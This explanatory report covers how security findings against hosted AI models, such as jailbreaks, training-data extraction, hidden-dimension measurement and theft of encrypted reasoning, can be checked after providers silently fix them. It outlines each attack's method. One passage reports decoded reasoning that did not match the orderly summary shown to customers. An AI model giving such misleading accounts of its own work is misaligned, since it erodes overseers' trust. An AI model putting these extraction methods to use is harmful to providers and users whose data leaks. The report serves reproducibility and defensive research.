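# Reproducing security findings about closed commercial AI models after the provider has fixed them

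## Why a fixed weakness in a hosted model is hard to test again

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their most capable AI language models only as hosted services. Outsiders can use these models through a chat page or an API, which lets programs send requests, but they don't have the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Independent researchers still test hosted models for security weaknesses. Many look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A researcher who finds one will often tell the provider, the company that runs the service. Once the provider changes the system in response, nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the version that failed. If the provider doesn't publicly disclose what it changed and when, the change is called a silent fix.

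When a provider fixes a weakness in a hosted model, it also removes the only system on which an outsider could have confirmed the weakness. This is no reason to leave a known weakness open, because a quick fix protects users and the people whom a misused model could harm.

A flaw in downloadable software can still be tested after the developers fix it. Anyone who keeps a copy of the flawed release can demonstrate the flaw years later, then install the next release alongside it and show that the flaw is gone. If the source code is public, they can also compare the two releases line by line to see what changed. This is possible even when the developers don't announce the fix. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Just-in-Time Detection of Silent Security Patches*, studied patches that open-source projects release without an advisory, often with a missing or misleading note on their purpose.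 Unannounced fixes leave users at risk, because users don't learn that they need the update while attackers target copies that still have the flaw. But the code changes are public, so Tang and colleagues could train a classifier to recognise security patches from them.

An open-weight model resembles downloadable software in that anyone can download its weights and run them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that a known version of such a model is fixed by definition, but still advises researchers to store a copy in case the original becomes unavailable. Outsiders can store only a hosted model's replies, so they lose access to the old version when the provider replaces it.

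### The layers of a hosted system

The model is only one part of what shapes a reply. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden instructions, filters, web search, customisation for individual users and undisclosed reasoning steps among the other possible influences. They call the result a credit assignment problem, because an outsider cannot tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from something around it. A provider can fix a security weakness in any of these layers without changing the model's name.

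A provider can train the model further until it refuses the reported input, then serve the new weights under the old name. OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its chat models, on 28 May 2026 and kept the name. A study that names only "GPT-5.5 Instant" could therefore be referring to any of at least two versions of the product.

Providers can change a model's hidden instructions more easily than they can retrain it. Most chat services put a block of text, the system prompt, in front of whatever the user types, and few providers publish it. Adding one sentence that tells the model to decline a certain kind of request may be enough to stop a reported attack from working. Language models react strongly to small differences in their prompts, as Michaelov and colleagues note, so an edit made for some other purpose may also break a jailbreak by accident.

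Filters are separate programs, usually small classifiers, that read the request or the reply and can block it. After a report from Amazon described a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and the service then notifies the user and passes the request to another model, Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the whole fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. Although Anthropic announced the fix, anyone who tries the technique on Fable 5 today will almost certainly be testing the classifier, and can no longer observe whether the model behind it would still respond as it did before.

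Routing can send a request to a different model from the one the researcher asked for. Anthropic lets API customers switch on a fallback, which sends a request declined by a safety classifier to a second model. In the default mode described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company picks the second model according to the type of refusal and can change its choice on its own servers. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation that allow one normally go straight to the second model for about an hour. Researchers can detect the switch by logging the response field that names the model that answered. If they log only the model they asked for, they may record an attack as a test of Fable 5 when only the second model received it.

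A provider can also redirect a model's name to a different model. Chauvin reports in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI announced the switch publicly, but anyone who missed the announcement and retested an old weakness would have been testing a model twice the size.

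Changes to the settings that an API accepts can also make a weakness hard to test again. Researchers often fix the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word), and some record log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, supports neither custom temperatures nor log probabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company removed temperature and two related settings from the message functions of its Python library. Neither company presented this as a security measure. Still, if a weakness appeared only at an unusual temperature, researchers would be unable to test for it once the provider stopped accepting that temperature, even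 if the model still had the weakness.

Account-specific rules are the easiest layer to overlook. They can cause two people who send the same request to the same model name to get different results. For example, when a customer sends a stored block of Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning back to the API, the API checks whether the customer has altered the earlier part of the conversation. If so, the request fails with an error by default for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. A replicator who opens a new account could therefore run into a rule that the original researcher's older account never triggered. Access can also depend on approval, as OpenAI limits some of its models for cybersecurity work to customers it has vetted.

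### Snapshots and aliases

Providers offer two kinds of model name, which differ in how precisely they identify the model to a later reader. A snapshot is a version offered under a fixed name, usually with a date in it. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" tracks the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI moved it several times during 2026. Google has a similar "latest" alias for its Gemini models, which it switches with each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Google says only that its stable names "usually don't change".

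A model's name does not reliably show whether it refers to a specific snapshot or is an alias. Anthropic used to put dates in its snapshot names and also offered shorter, undated aliases, so "claude-sonnet-4-5" meant the most recent dated snapshot of that model. It dropped the dates starting with the 4.6 generation, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks like an alias but is a snapshot, as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains.

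A finding reported against a snapshot is easier to test again than one reported against an alias, because the weights should at least be the same. Anthropic commits to leaving the weights and configuration behind a model name unchanged, but says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change over time. It describes the effects as occasional and minor, which is probably right for ordinary customers. A security researcher, however, may be testing the safety classifier itself, and the Fable 5 repair took one technique from working to failing in more than 99% of cases.

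OpenAI has recorded similar but more routine changes. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and said the weights had not changed. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it corrected a fault in how both models took in images, without changing their names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An attack that hides instructions in an image could easily have worked on 24 September and failed on 26 September, or the reverse.

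Michaelov and colleagues argue that for outside research to be reliable, a provider must let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that it will do both. They knew of no provider that met all three conditions. Anthropic's fixed model names partly meet the first, but outsiders have to trust the company that the model behind each name stays the same, and Anthropic eventually retires every snapshot. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum notice periods before a model is removed. It makes an exception where safety or compliance concerns call for a faster timeline, and a serious security report could trigger that exception.

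### What saved transcripts can and cannot settle

Researchers who expect a model to disappear can at least save every output they get from it. How much this helps depends on whether someone later wants to reproduce the finding or replicate it. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproduction as getting the same result from the original study's data and code, and replication as collecting new data to answer the same question.

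Transcripts are enough for reproduction. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models propose testable research ideas, keeps every raw API response in its repository. Its analysis scripts read only those files, so the calculations come out the same each time. A jailbreak study could do the same. A second team could then recompute the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge (a person or a program) counts as successful. The team could also read the replies and decide that the judge was too generous, or apply a stricter judge.

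They could not find out whether the same input would have worked the next day or from another account, or whether the researcher had left out a run of failures. Answering those questions requires new replies from the old system. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) shows how quickly models can become unavailable even without a security fix. Its measurements date from 30 May to 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten of the fifteen models it had named were gone. The raw outputs survive, but neither the original team nor a reviewer can query those models again.

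One success shows that a jailbreak can work, but replication is still useful, because a transcript is a text file and proves the success only to readers who trust whoever saved it. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model as sufficient for an existence proof, a demonstration that something is possible, but accept it for evaluating a model's behaviour only in principle. A success rate, or a comparison showing that one model is weaker than another, is a claim of the second, more demanding kind.

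### Four explanations of a failed replication

Suppose a second team sends the original inputs to the same model name a month after the report, and none succeed. The provider may have fixed the weakness, or something else in the hosted system may have changed. The failures may also be due to chance, or the original claim may have been wrong.

Unrelated changes to a model can look much like a security fix. In *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of machine translation, a model served under an alias changed its behaviour partway through the work. With identical code, prompts and settings, the average output fell from 244 characters to 34, and 185 of 300 outputs were empty because the model's reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer. This had no evident connection with security. In a jailbreak test, however, a judge looking for harmful content would have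 scored every empty reply as a failed attack, so the success rate could have fallen by more than half even though the safeguards had not changed.

Chance affects a retest because hosted models do not give the same reply every time. Even the log probabilities vary between identical requests, which Chauvin attributes to how graphics processors carry out the computation. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, and thirty attempts about 4% of the time, even if nothing has changed.

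A lenient judge or a mislabelled model version is enough to make an original finding wrong, and such errors are hard to confirm later. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes attempts to repeat published experiments that relied on commercial models. For one earlier study, thirty repetitions produced 95% intervals that contained none of the published results. Such a gap would be expected if the model had changed since publication, but also if the published results had never been sound.

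The second team can check for two of the four explanations. More attempts make chance an unlikely cause. Harmless control inputs may expose a broad disturbance, such as the empty outputs, if the first team also ran them and kept the replies. Outside monitoring can sometimes show that a system changed, and Chauvin reports several undisclosed changes found this way, but it doesn't show why. A change in the week after the report is more likely to be a fix, but providers change their systems often enough that the timing could be a coincidence.

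A team that cannot reproduce a reported weakness needs either the old system or a statement from the provider to tell whether the weakness was fixed or never existed. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic confirmed that the reported technique had elicited a behaviour the safeguards covered, though it disputed how much this mattered. It also named the classifier as the remedy, so there is a documented explanation if an attempt to reproduce the finding fails today.

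After a silent fix, the second team has neither. All four explanations predict the refusals it observed, so the refusals do little to show which one is right. A researcher cannot show that a correct finding was correct, and can keep defending a mistaken one by saying that the provider must have patched it.

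## Three published findings and what could be checked after the fix

Between 2023 and 2026, three research teams extracted information that the providers of hosted models meant to keep hidden: training text from ChatGPT, exact measurements of several OpenAI models, and the private reasoning of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The providers then changed their services, so outsiders can no longer run the tests as published and need other evidence to check whether the findings were right.

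Language models make things up, which makes findings like these even harder to verify. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tried to extract the hidden instructions of GPT and Claude models through their APIs, and the models supplied plausible ones. He eventually concluded that neither model has any hidden instructions when a program calls it through the API (Green 2026, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). The credibility of a recovered secret therefore depends on what researchers can compare it with. The three teams compared theirs with public web text, OpenAI's internal records and the token counts that providers use for billing. Of these, an outsider can still consult only the web text.

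### Training text from ChatGPT (2023)

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues claimed that an outsider could get ChatGPT to output passages of its training data word for word. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI offered through its API. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI.

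The model looked safe when given ordinary prompts. Only 0.02% of 50 million tokens of output belonged to passages the team could find in public text. The team then discovered that a certain kind of repetitive request made the model stop behaving like a chat assistant and give out training text at about 150 times the earlier rate. They collected more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in API fees, the longest over 4,000 characters. Some passages contained personal details of real people.

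OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team used four public collections of web text, nine terabytes in all, as a substitute. They counted an output as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. To see how long a coincidental match could be, they looked for overlaps among news articles written after the largest collections were compiled. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. This threshold makes false matches unlikely, but the method missed many real ones. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 on the web, while the collections contained only 70. The 10,000 passages are therefore a minimum count of the memorised text the team extracted for $200.

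Nasr and colleagues also tested nine models whose training data are public. Searching the real training data showed that their counting method works when the right answer is available. This result gives weaker support to the claim about ChatGPT, because the technique used there was specific to gpt-3.5-turbo and failed on every other production model they tried. The open-weight model LLaMA 7B also strayed from the task when it had to repeat itself, but it did not output training text.

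For a closer check, the team used a second OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. They gave it the opening of each of the 1,000 longest passages recovered from ChatGPT and asked for the next 50 tokens. It completed them correctly 75% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the chat model. If two models with different later training can both reproduce the same passages, the passages probably come from training data the models share. The test used no repetitive requests, so a filter against them would not have stopped anyone from repeating it while OpenAI still offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

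The team found the weakness on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days for a fix. Their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), is dated 28 November, the ninetieth day.

The date of the fix is less clear. According to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, OpenAI had begun to filter prompts that repeated a single token by the time the paper came out. News outlets reported that the change came after the paper. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reported that the chatbot now flagged such requests as violations. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* described the same warning in its own test and noted that OpenAI's terms banned automated data extraction but did not mention repetition. Both accounts could be right, since Dropbox looked at the API and the outlets looked at the chat page,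 and OpenAI may have changed the two at different times. A replicator who tried the technique in October 2023 and failed could not tell from these accounts whether the filter was already in place.

In January 2024 Dropbox reported a related weakness, which OpenAI confirmed and patched. This suggests that the first fix covered one form of request and left the underlying problem in place. The report also led OpenAI to confirm a finding of this type to people who had no part in the original study.

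Readers can still search the web for the 100 longest passages, which Nasr and colleagues printed. A match proves that the text was not invented, but not that ChatGPT produced it, because anyone can copy a passage from a web page into a transcript. The best evidence that ChatGPT did produce it comes from several researchers outside the team, who independently noticed the same strange behaviour in early August 2023, before OpenAI received the report. At least one of them posted about it on Twitter. They did not realise that the output was training data, so they had no reason to make it fit the later claim.

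The estimate of how much more text ChatGPT could have given out can no longer be tested. Nasr and colleagues used the Good-Turing method, which predicts how likely the next sample is to be new from how often each item has appeared so far. If most items have appeared only once, many others are probably still unseen. Over 93% of the ChatGPT passages had appeared only once, and the method gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They advised against relying on that number because the estimate for the open model GPT-Neo 6B had settled only after 500 million examples, and they had well under a thousandth as many from ChatGPT. Assuming that ChatGPT would follow a similar curve to GPT-Neo, they guessed that it could have given out hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. Checking that guess would have taken far more queries to the unfiltered model.

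### The dimensions of OpenAI's models (2024)

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) is about finding a model's hidden dimension, which is an exact number. Before a language model picks the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden dimension. Larger models usually have a larger *h*. A final layer, the matrix *W*, turns the list into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. OpenAI had never confirmed the hidden dimensions of the models studied.

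An outsider can infer the hidden dimension, *h*, because the vocabulary is much larger. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the publicly known hidden dimensions in this study range from 768 to 8,192. The scores for a prompt *p* are *W*·*g*(*p*), where *g*(*p*) is the internal state, a list of *h* numbers. At most *h* score lists can therefore be linearly independent, and the rest are weighted sums of those. With enough varied prompts, the number of independent lists equals *h*, provided that *W* and the collected internal states both have full rank. Because computers round numbers, the team looked for the point where the singular values, which measure the contribution of each independent direction, suddenly drop to almost zero.

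The team spent under $20 in total to find that OpenAI's ada model has a hidden dimension of 1,024 and babbage one of 2,048, and to recover the entire final layer of both. The recovery is exact only up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, where *h* is the hidden dimension. They also measured the hidden dimension of babbage-002, which is 1,536, and of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. In one sentence they report recovering the full layer of all five models, but their results table lists that step as not carried out on babbage-002 and the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, to protect the weights. The table is more specific and gives a reason, so it is safer to assume that they recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage.

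OpenAI gave permission before the extraction. Afterwards, it compared the five extracted sizes with the correct ones and confirmed that all were exactly right. The recovered weights also closely matched the real ones, with a typical error below 0.0007 after alignment. At OpenAI's request, the team left the sizes of both gpt-3.5-turbo models out of the paper. They then deleted all the data from the attack.

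Nobody can compare a new estimate with the two unpublished numbers, because readers know only that the numbers are correct. Because the team deleted the data, nobody can reproduce the 1,024 or the 2,048 either. The result for OpenAI's models depends almost entirely on a confirmation that readers know about only through the paper.

The authors had ties to both companies whose services they attacked, since nine of the fourteen worked at Google DeepMind and Eric Wallace worked at OpenAI. The confirmation did not come from a disinterested party, and a suspicious reader could ask whether the collaboration made either side less critical. But OpenAI had little to gain from agreeing that outsiders had correctly measured something it wanted to keep secret. If the numbers had been wrong, the easiest thing for OpenAI would have been to say so.

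The tests on open models don't depend on OpenAI's statements. Carlini and colleagues applied the basic method to six models with known dimensions, and the table compares their estimates with the true values.

| Open model | True hidden dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
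| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

Five of the six estimates are off by at most one. The exception is GPT-2 Small, which according to the team uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. So the method measures how many dimensions a model uses, which is usually but not always the number its designers chose. Anyone with the weights can repeat these six tests today and get the same results.

But they cover only part of what the team did to OpenAI. On an open model, a researcher can read all the scores directly. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for just a few tokens at a time, so the team first had to reconstruct the full list of scores. The team measured the accuracy of that step separately, and the best version agreed with the true scores to about 23 bits. A replicator could still test the whole procedure by simulating the old API around an open model. This would show that the procedure worked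 under the simulated API's rules, but not that OpenAI's service followed those rules.

Carlini and colleagues give the order of events in the main text without calendar dates. They reported the attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper appeared at a conference in 2024. The changes block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper lists several possible defences, such as refusing requests that combine two particular API settings, but doesn't identify which ones each company chose. OpenAI had also deprecated ada, babbage and babbage-002 by then. Since GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities, the version of the attack that the team ran in 2024 cannot be run on that model.

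Finlayson and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues cite this as proof that malicious actors could have found it too, and use it as an argument for publishing. The overlap is also good evidence that the weakness existed, because two groups are unlikely to make the same mistake about the same interface. It supports the specific figures for ada and babbage only to the extent that Finlayson and colleagues measured those models.

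### Hidden reasoning from three providers (2026)

Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hide these notes from customers, partly because competitors could train models on them. The companies avoid storing the notes on their servers by sending them to the customer's program as an encrypted block, which the program returns with its next request.

Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted such blocks in conversations and accounts other than the ones they came from. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number then turned up unprompted in a new session on a different account. He tried hard to extract more valuable secrets this way but failed, and he told readers not to expect much of the result.

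Green reported the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic before he published his post on 29 May 2026. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the problem, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications, though it might warn developers in its documentation. Only Anthropic gave that answer, but later accounts attribute it to both providers. Green does not mention a report to Google.

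Unlike outside replicators, OpenAI had full access to the original, unfixed system, yet it did not reproduce the finding. Because the two companies were not concerned, other researchers could still test the reported weakness, which is unusual.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, tested the flaw in early July, about five weeks after Green's post. They confirmed that blocks from one session worked in another, and extended the tests to Google's Gemini models. They also showed that a weaker model could output a stronger model's hidden reasoning in plain text if both came from the same provider. Their study is a full replication of the basic flaw.

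The paper's results differ from Green's on one point. Green had found that OpenAI's blocks also worked across different models but that Claude models resisted this. Panfilov and colleagues reported that in July any Claude model they tested could take in the reasoning of any other, except that only Fable 5 accepted blocks from Fable 5. Anthropic may have changed its service in between, or Green may have used different models or arranged the conversation differently. Since the fix, nobody outside Anthropic can determine which explanation is correct.

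The team had no original text to check the recovered reasoning against, so for each of 120 programming problems per model, they compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the API reported for the strong model. They assumed the reported numbers were exact because the providers bill by them. In a summary on the website of the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues give a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82% to 89% of the recovered texts within 5% of the expected length.

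A paraphrase of the right length would also pass this test, and the team accept that they cannot verify every token. Some developers publish complete logs of their AI agents' work without knowing what the encrypted reasoning blocks in them contain. The team then collected 6,708 such logs from GitHub and Hugging Face, decoded 315,320 blocks, and had a language model flag private information. They report 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. About 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9% of the logs contained at least one leak.

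The paper also gives two larger totals that are easy to confuse with the headline figures. The team counted 912 distinct items across three categories, including items from benchmark runs in which the "personal data" belonged to invented people. Restricting the count to genuine user sessions left 704, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Of these, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible part of the log, and the other 640 appeared there too. The team do not present it this way, but those 640 matches are better evidence of accurate decoding than the lengths are, because a decoding model that saw only the encrypted block could hardly have guessed a password that was also in the readable text.

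Nobody can recount these items, because the team deleted the recovered secrets as soon as the automated labelling and counting were finished. Deleting them was right, since some might still have opened real accounts, but a second team now cannot apply a stricter judge or find out how many of the 182 credentials were placeholders. The encrypted blocks may still be online, but outsiders can no longer read them. Even before the fix, cost would have discouraged many groups from a full replication, because the study used about $30,000 in API credits.

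Panfilov and colleagues informed the three providers, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing in August. The companies had learned of the problem the month before, according to *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* in the Italian outlet Assodigitale. All three providers acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. According to the summary on Snyk's website, the providers mostly tied each block more closely to its origin, for example by making it valid only in the conversation and for the model that produced it. The paper includes a note that, as of August 2026, its main extraction results are no longer reproducible because of these changes, so later readers won't mistake a failed attempt for a refutation.

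The companies publicly confirmed much less than the team claimed. According to Assodigitale, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company was working on short-term measures against the behaviour in the report. He added that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys, entered Anthropic's infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems. Google and OpenAI did not comment. None of this confirms the counts or the accuracy of the decoded text. In the summary on Snyk's website, the authors treat the quick response as proof of how serious the problem was. The response is reasonable evidence that the providers saw a real flaw worth closing, but they would probably have closed it just as fast if the true number of leaked credentials had been 20.

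Panfilov told reporters that some reasoning could still be extracted after the August repair and that a complete fix would require redesigning the APIs. That same month, Xint, a company that looks for software vulnerabilities, found another way to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, Xint recovered reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol through a feature that the repair did not cover. OpenAI confirmed the flaw, paid $6,000 and fixed it on 23 October without publicly describing the fix. Xint published its work three days later. The claim about OpenAI is now more credible because a separate team recovered the same kind of material by different means, but Xint's work provides no evidence about Anthropic or Google.

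For a few weeks, the flaw also let Panfilov and colleagues compare the reasoning summaries that providers show customers with the decoded originals. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a competition problem, and the summary described an orderly calculation. In the decoded text, the model began by recognising the problem and writing down the answer. The team report a considerable number of such mismatches but no rate. The providers' fix removed the means of measuring one, so the claim about how far customers can trust the summaries now depends on a handful of printed examples.

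One part of the study can still be tested because it used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team started Kimi's reasoning with a short piece of decoded Claude reasoning, and Kimi's answers shifted towards Claude's style and sometimes nearly matched its wording. Outsiders can download Kimi K3 and repeat this with the fragments in the paper. The result shows how Kimi behaves, but it is at best indirect evidence that the fragments are genuine.

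### How strong the substitutes are

Confirmation from the provider is the best substitute for reproducing a finding when the provider knows the correct answer and checks a specific claim against it, as OpenAI did for the hidden dimensions. An acknowledgement followed by a fix is much weaker evidence, because it makes it likely that a flaw existed but doesn't show how often the attack worked or how much it revealed. A provider's failure to confirm a finding is, by itself, only weak evidence against it, as Green's experience with OpenAI shows.

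Open models are useful only if the weakness is in something they share with the hosted system. Memorised text and the shape of the final layer are properties of language models in general, so Nasr and Carlini could test their measurements on open models where the answers were already known. The flaw in the encrypted blocks was in the providers' APIs, which downloadable models don't include.

Independent discovery protects against error and dishonesty by a single team, especially when the other teams did not know of the original claim. It usually confirms that a weakness existed but provides little evidence of its size. The later discoveries by Dropbox and Xint partly make up for the loss of the old system. Each company found a related weakness in the repaired service, which OpenAI confirmed, but neither repeated the original test.

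Saved outputs are the strongest evidence when readers can compare them with something outside the researchers' control, as they can with the ChatGPT passages. Of these substitutes, only saved outputs depend mainly on the researchers' own decisions, both during the study and when they agree with the provider on what to publish. The most sensitive material is the hardest to keep, and two of the three teams deleted the data a sceptic would have needed, both for good reasons.

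| Substitute for replication | Nasr and colleagues: training text | Carlini and colleagues: hidden dimensions | Panfilov and colleagues: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider confirmation | Moderate: OpenAI worked with the team on the fix and later confirmed a related weakness, but no figures | Strong: OpenAI confirmed all five sizes, two of them unpublished; one author worked there | Moderate for the flaw: all three providers acknowledged the report. None for the counts |
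| Open-model tests | Strong for the counting method, weak for the claim about ChatGPT | Strong for the method: anyone can repeat the six tests | None for the flaw, which was in the APIs |
| Independent discovery | Moderate: others saw the behaviour in August 2023 without recognising training data | Strong for the weakness, through Finlayson and colleagues; uncertain for the exact sizes | Strong for OpenAI, through Green and Xint; moderate for Anthropic, through Green; none for Google or the counts |
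| Saved outputs | Moderate: readers can find the printed passages on the web, but cannot prove that ChatGPT produced them | None for OpenAI's models: the team deleted the data | Weak: printed examples remain, but the team deleted the secrets behind the counts |

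## Recording and measuring a test so that it can be compared later

Once researchers report a weakness, the provider may fix it before they can collect details they forgot to save. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared success rates from published jailbreak studies. The saved data were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates, so the team ran new experiments. This was possible because they were testing Llama 2, an open-weight model.

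### The record to make before reporting

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) list the minimum that another researcher would need to check a jailbreak study's numbers and repeat the study. They don't claim that all of it is available for their own experiments. They tested open-weight models. For a hosted system, the time, place and account of each request also matter, so the table adds these to their list.

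| What to record | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The model name sent and the model name returned | An alias or a fallback may have led to a different model |
| The time of every request, with the time zone | The test has to be placed before or after a change |
| Region, web address of the service and any cloud platform in between | The provider may introduce a change in one place first |
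| Account type, age and special approvals | Some rules apply only to certain accounts |
| All settings, including defaults and settings the API rejected | A default can change without any change in the researcher's code |
| Full requests and replies, with any system prompt and tools | A second team can repeat the test and apply another judge |
| Every attempt in order, with errors, retries and the rule for stopping | Nobody can calculate a rate from the successes alone |
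| The judge's version, instructions, settings, raw scores and threshold | A different judge can change the rate more than a fix does |
| Replies to unaltered requests and to harmless control prompts | They show what the attack added and whether the service was working normally |

The simplest way to record most of the details needed for a later comparison is to save each response exactly as the API delivers it, before any script extracts the text. Raw responses contain fields that seem unimportant at the time, such as the reason a reply ended. Many APIs also return an identifier for each request. If the provider later disputes the finding, it can use the identifier to find the call in its logs, as long as it still has them.

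When an attack takes several turns, the record needs to include the whole conversation. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco with single requests and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently under the two methods. A replicator who has only the final message cannot know which kind of test to repeat.

Testers should record failed attempts in separate categories for model refusals, filter blocks, technical errors and empty replies. Only the refusals and blocks relate to safeguards.

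The team should also send each harmful request in its original wording, with the same settings and as many times as the attacked version. Nguyen and colleagues call this a matched baseline. Without it, nobody can tell whether the attack worked any better than repeating the original request.

Harmless control prompts are ordinary questions with answers that are easy to check. Researchers have to score the answers by content, because the wording can vary even when nothing has changed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero, the setting that should produce the least variation. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A team can also keep sending its controls after the study as monitoring probes.

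### Dating a file before anyone can read it

Researchers usually can't publish their record during an embargo, and a sceptic may later suspect that they wrote or improved it after the fix. They can remove part of this suspicion with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-3-512, for example, produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string.

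The researchers put the record into a file, add a long random number and compute the file's hash. They publish only the hash, in a place where somebody else controls the date, such as a public mailing list. After the embargo they release the file or show it privately to a reviewer, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, this exact file existed no later than the day the hash was published. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the contents of a short or predictable file and check each guess by hashing it.

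Anthropic (2026) does this for weaknesses that its models find in open-source software. Its public ledger held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. Anthropic computes each hash from the details of one finding, which its *About this dashboard* calls the preimage. The company reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends.

Anthropic warns that the "date committed" beside each hash comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. The safe date to use is therefore one on which someone outside the company can show that the hash was already public. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's totals on a public security mailing list on 23 May, which provides this kind of evidence for the totals. A post that quoted the hashes would date them in the same way.

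A hash does not prove that a file's contents are true, because a researcher can hash an invented transcript or remove failed attempts from a real one before hashing it. A dated hash shows that the file existed by that date, but not that the test happened on the day given in the transcript. A dishonest researcher could also publish the hashes of several contradictory files and later release only the file that turned out to be right. Readers should therefore ask how many hashes a team has published and what became of the files it did not release.

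Hashes also don't prove that a list is complete. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, noticed that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. By November Anthropic's dashboard listed it. Garrity could spot the gap because the flaw was publicly known. Outsiders can't spot missing jailbreak attempts in the same way, because only the research team knows how many it made.

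### Deleting sensitive data without losing the evidence

Some records contain material that researchers should not keep, such as strangers' passwords or personal details. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* describes the security of its systems and user data as the company's top priority, and few providers would accept future replication as a reason to store such data. But deleting it can make a published count impossible to check, as happened in the study of hidden reasoning.

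A team can avoid much of this loss if it plans the deletion before the test. For each sensitive item, it can keep the type, the length, the place in the record and the judge's label. It can also ask somebody outside the team to check the labels on a random sample before it deletes the items. If this person checks 50 items and disagrees with five of the labels, later readers can estimate that roughly 4% to 21% of all the labels are wrong, without seeing the items.

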